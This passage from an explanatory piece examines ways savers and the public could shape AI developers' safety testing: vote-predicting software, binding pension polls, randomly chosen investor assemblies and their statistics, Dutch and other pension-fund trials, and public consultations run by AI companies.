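If the software predicts each saver's view correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are equally common in both directions, it would cast 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 64%, of the votes in favour, close to the true 70%. If it were right only 60% of the time, the figure would be 54%. Accuracy matters less here than whom the software votes for: the result is 5.8 points if it votes for everyone and 0.16 if it votes only for those who sign up. But mistakes that all lean one way can turn a majority into a minority. If the software misread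 40% of the supporters as opponents and made no other mistakes, it would cast only 42% of the votes in favour.

Savers could not easily detect such a lean, so someone independent would need to compare the software's votes with real savers' answers. There is also an obvious conflict of interest if the manager buys the model from Microsoft or Google and then uses it to vote on safety tests at the same company. The better the software gets at predicting what people would think after studying a question, the harder its predictions are to check against anything they have said.

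### Polls that bind a pension fund

A manager can learn what most savers want by surveying a random sample of them. A sample of 3,186 people would estimate a 70% majority to within about 1.6 percentage points in 19 cases out of 20. The manager can ask the safety question directly and at little cost, which fixes the problems with both asking and translation. The error from people who refuse to answer may be larger than the sampling error, and a bigger sample does not remove it.

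For *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, Bauer, Ruof and Smeets surveyed 1,669 and then 3,186 members of a Dutch pension fund. The fund gave its members a real vote on its sustainable-investment policy, asking whether it should press companies on four of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals instead of three. The board committed in advance to follow the result, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Members voted 67.9% in favour and 10.8% against.

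The vote is better evidence than an ordinary survey because it had consequences. *Get Real! Your Pension Fund Participants Want to Invest More Sustainably*, the fund's own summary by Upperman, Groot and colleagues, reports that neither expected returns nor confusion nor lack of information drove members' choices. But engaging on one more goal is a modest request, and members might answer differently if the question named a trade-off, such as delaying a profitable AI model.

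Brav and colleagues discuss a plan by the law professors Jill Fisch and Jeff Schwartz for mutual fund managers to survey savers but keep casting the votes themselves. They expect managers to keep the questions short and broad, because savers won't answer long surveys and detailed ones cost money. The manager would then have to interpret the answers, and a saver who objected to excessive pay might sue if the manager approved a package of nearly $100 million because rivals pay as much. A question about publishing safety tests leaves less room for interpretation, though the manager would still have to decide what counts as "independent" and "major".

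A pension fund that polls its members also has few votes to cast. If it owns 0.1% of Microsoft, it can move at most 0.1% of the vote, however well it knows its members' views. To have more influence, it could tell its managers to vote the same way at every AI developer, or publish the poll results before other investors vote.

### Assemblies of randomly chosen investors

Most savers have never thought about which safety tests an AI developer should publish. A poll records whatever they say on the spot, whereas an assembly gives a few of them time to study the question. Hart and colleagues propose that each large index fund draw 150 of its investors at random every autumn. The process would work like this:

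1. Members receive information on issues from recent company ballots, meet for a weekend and choose at least two topics.
2. A committee of ten members decides which information and experts the assembly needs.
3. Members study the material for a month.
4. They meet for a second weekend and write voting guidelines for the next year. Hart and colleagues set the threshold for approving a position at 60%.

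The fund could overrule the guidelines at first, but would have to justify this in detail. Investors who wanted to vote for themselves could opt out.

If the assembly supported the safety tests and the manager followed it in all its funds, the manager's whole 9% would go to the proposal. If the same happened at all of the Big Three, which cast an estimated 29% of the votes, support would rise from 27.5% to 56.5% and the proposal would pass. No other reform in the table could achieve this, and assemblies could do so only because the votes of the 30% of savers who disagree would also go to the proposal. Hart and colleagues would start with S&P 500 funds, which hold only part of each manager's stake, so the first assemblies would shift fewer votes.

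An assembly could also fix the ballot step by asking the fund to file a proposal itself. But members choose their own topics and might well prefer climate or animal welfare to AI.

A group of 150 can misjudge the majority by chance. Under a simple majority rule, a position held by 49% of savers would win more than a third of the time. Raising the threshold to 60% makes this very unlikely, but blocks some popular positions as well. If a proportion *p* of savers want the tests and the assembly needs more than 90 votes, the chance that it supports them is:

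sum over k = 91 to 150 of C(150, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(150 − k)

With *p* at 70%, the assembly almost always supports the tests. At 60%, the chance that it does is slightly under half, and at 55% it is about one in ten. Hart and colleagues accept this because they think that, at least initially, adopting something most people oppose is worse than missing something most people support. For safety tests, failing to detect majority support could do serious harm.

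Cost is the smallest obstacle. Hart and colleagues estimate that two weekends in person would cost $1.1 million, including travel and pay. Spread over the $1.2 trillion in Vanguard's S&P 500 funds, that is just under one cent a year for a saver with $10,000.

Some other problems are harder:

- **Wealth.** Investors get lottery tickets in proportion to their money. If half the investors have $20,000 each and half have $10,000, the first half gets 100 of the 150 seats. Each member then has one vote, and nobody can hold two seats, which limits only the very largest investors.
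- **Pressure on members.** Brav and colleagues worry that members may not work hard and that someone could buy them off. Hart and colleagues would keep names and votes secret, and point out that members have no political career to protect.
- **The law.** US pension law requires plans to hold assets exclusively to provide benefits to members, and scholars disagree about whether this allows trustees to give up returns for members' values. Vanguard has a further difficulty, because its coal settlement requires its stewardship team to vote solely for the best long-term returns.

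Assemblies also leave founder control at Meta and Anthropic untouched.

### What happened when pension funds tried it

The most thorough trial took place at Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the Dutch fund that had held the earlier member vote. In 2024 the fund invited 20,000 randomly selected members to a three-day assembly, offering €360, travel expenses and childcare (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, *Investor Democracy*, 2026). Only 154 replied, fewer than one in a hundred. The organisers chose 53 who matched the membership on characteristics such as age, income and ethnicity, and 49 attended.

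At the start, 67% of the participants surveyed had no opinion on how much the fund should invest sustainably. By the end, this had fallen to 16%, and the share who wanted more sustainable investment had risen from 24% to 63%. Their willingness to accept lower returns hardly changed. What they learned seems to have helped them apply values they already had, although a before-and-after comparison of 43 people can't rule out other explanations. Software trained on savers' first answers may therefore represent them poorly, since most of these savers had no opinion at first.

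The assembly sent the board 49 recommendations. The board could accept each one, reject it with an explanation, or decide that it needed wider support. It put one to a binding vote of the membership: whether to expand lending to unlisted companies for projects with social or environmental goals. Voters were told that this could reduce their pensions. The vote drew 13,619 members. Among those with an opinion, nearly half favoured expansion and fewer than one in six wanted to stop. The board committed to raising these investments from €300 million to €1.2 billion.

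This comes closer than any shareholder vote on AI to passing the test of whether different views would have led to a different decision, because members knew in advance that the fund would follow the result. But the board could carry out this decision with its own money, whereas if members had asked for safety tests at Microsoft, the fund would have had to persuade the company.

The trial also shows how far an assembly's views can move from those of the people it represents. In a survey on its last day, 85% of participants supported expansion, compared with 48% in the wider vote. Because the participants knew more, their view may be a better guide to what members would want after studying the question, but it was not what members wanted at the time. Following the assembly with a full vote, as this fund did, reveals that difference but brings back the problem of getting members to reply.

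Bauer, Cooper and colleagues tested whether an assembly can influence other savers. Savers who heard about its recommendation were 8.6 percentage points more likely to support expansion. Those who heard only that other savers had recommended it, with no mention of the three days of study, were 7.6 points more likely. The researchers could not distinguish the two effects. Savers apparently cared what people like them thought, but gave little extra weight to how those people had reached their view.

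Elsewhere, assemblies have given non-binding advice. Nest, a British pension scheme with £60 billion, brought together 52 randomly selected members, who made 37 recommendations. According to IPE, a pensions news outlet, they wanted investments with wider social benefits, without sacrificing diversification and financial discipline. In Norway, seven nonprofits organised a panel of 56 citizens on how to use the country's oil fund, and its 19 recommendations went to parliament in May 2025. The Norwegian model suits AI better than a savers' assembly in one respect, because people took part as citizens, regardless of their savings.

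### Asking the public directly

An AI developer can also consult the public without going through shareholders. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI funded ten teams that year to test ways of gathering public views. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and revised some of its written rules. Hart and colleagues describe a Meta forum in October 2023 where 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed and voted on principles for how generative AI should deal with users.

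| Channel | Who is asked | What the answer binds |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's menu | Savers in eligible funds | Their portion of the fund's votes |
| Dutch pension vote | Members of one fund | The fund's own investments |
| Proposed investor assembly | 150 investors, drawn by money invested | Nothing at first |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | One experimental model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people worldwide | Nothing |
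| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Nothing |

Direct consultation reaches people who own no shares and lets developers ask them about a model's behaviour in plain language. It also works at a company whose founders control every vote. But the developer chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. All three companies asked how their models should behave, which is much easier to adjust than a release date or a testing budget. Shareholders can say less about the details, but at Microsoft or Amazon they can vote against directors who ignore them.

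A shareholder proposal could combine the two approaches by asking a developer to hold an assembly of the public on safety testing and to publish a reply to every recommendation, as the Dutch board had to do. Investors are more willing to support requests like this, which ask for a process and leave the decision to the company. The weakness is that a company can meet the request by explaining why it will change nothing.

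### Signs that a channel is failing

A saver, trustee or campaigner can look for these:

- The manager announces how many people have joined but not how many votes changed as a result.
- Savers' answers on AI change from one year to the next, and the fund's votes on AI do not.
- Savers can't find out, before they choose, how a policy would vote on a request for safety tests.
- The people who ran a consultation also chose its topic, its experts and the wording of its conclusions.
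- A fund or developer rejects recommendations without giving written reasons.
- Most outside shareholders support a request, and the company describes the result only as a defeat.
- The developer publishes a new report or principle, but its next model goes through the same tests on the same schedule.
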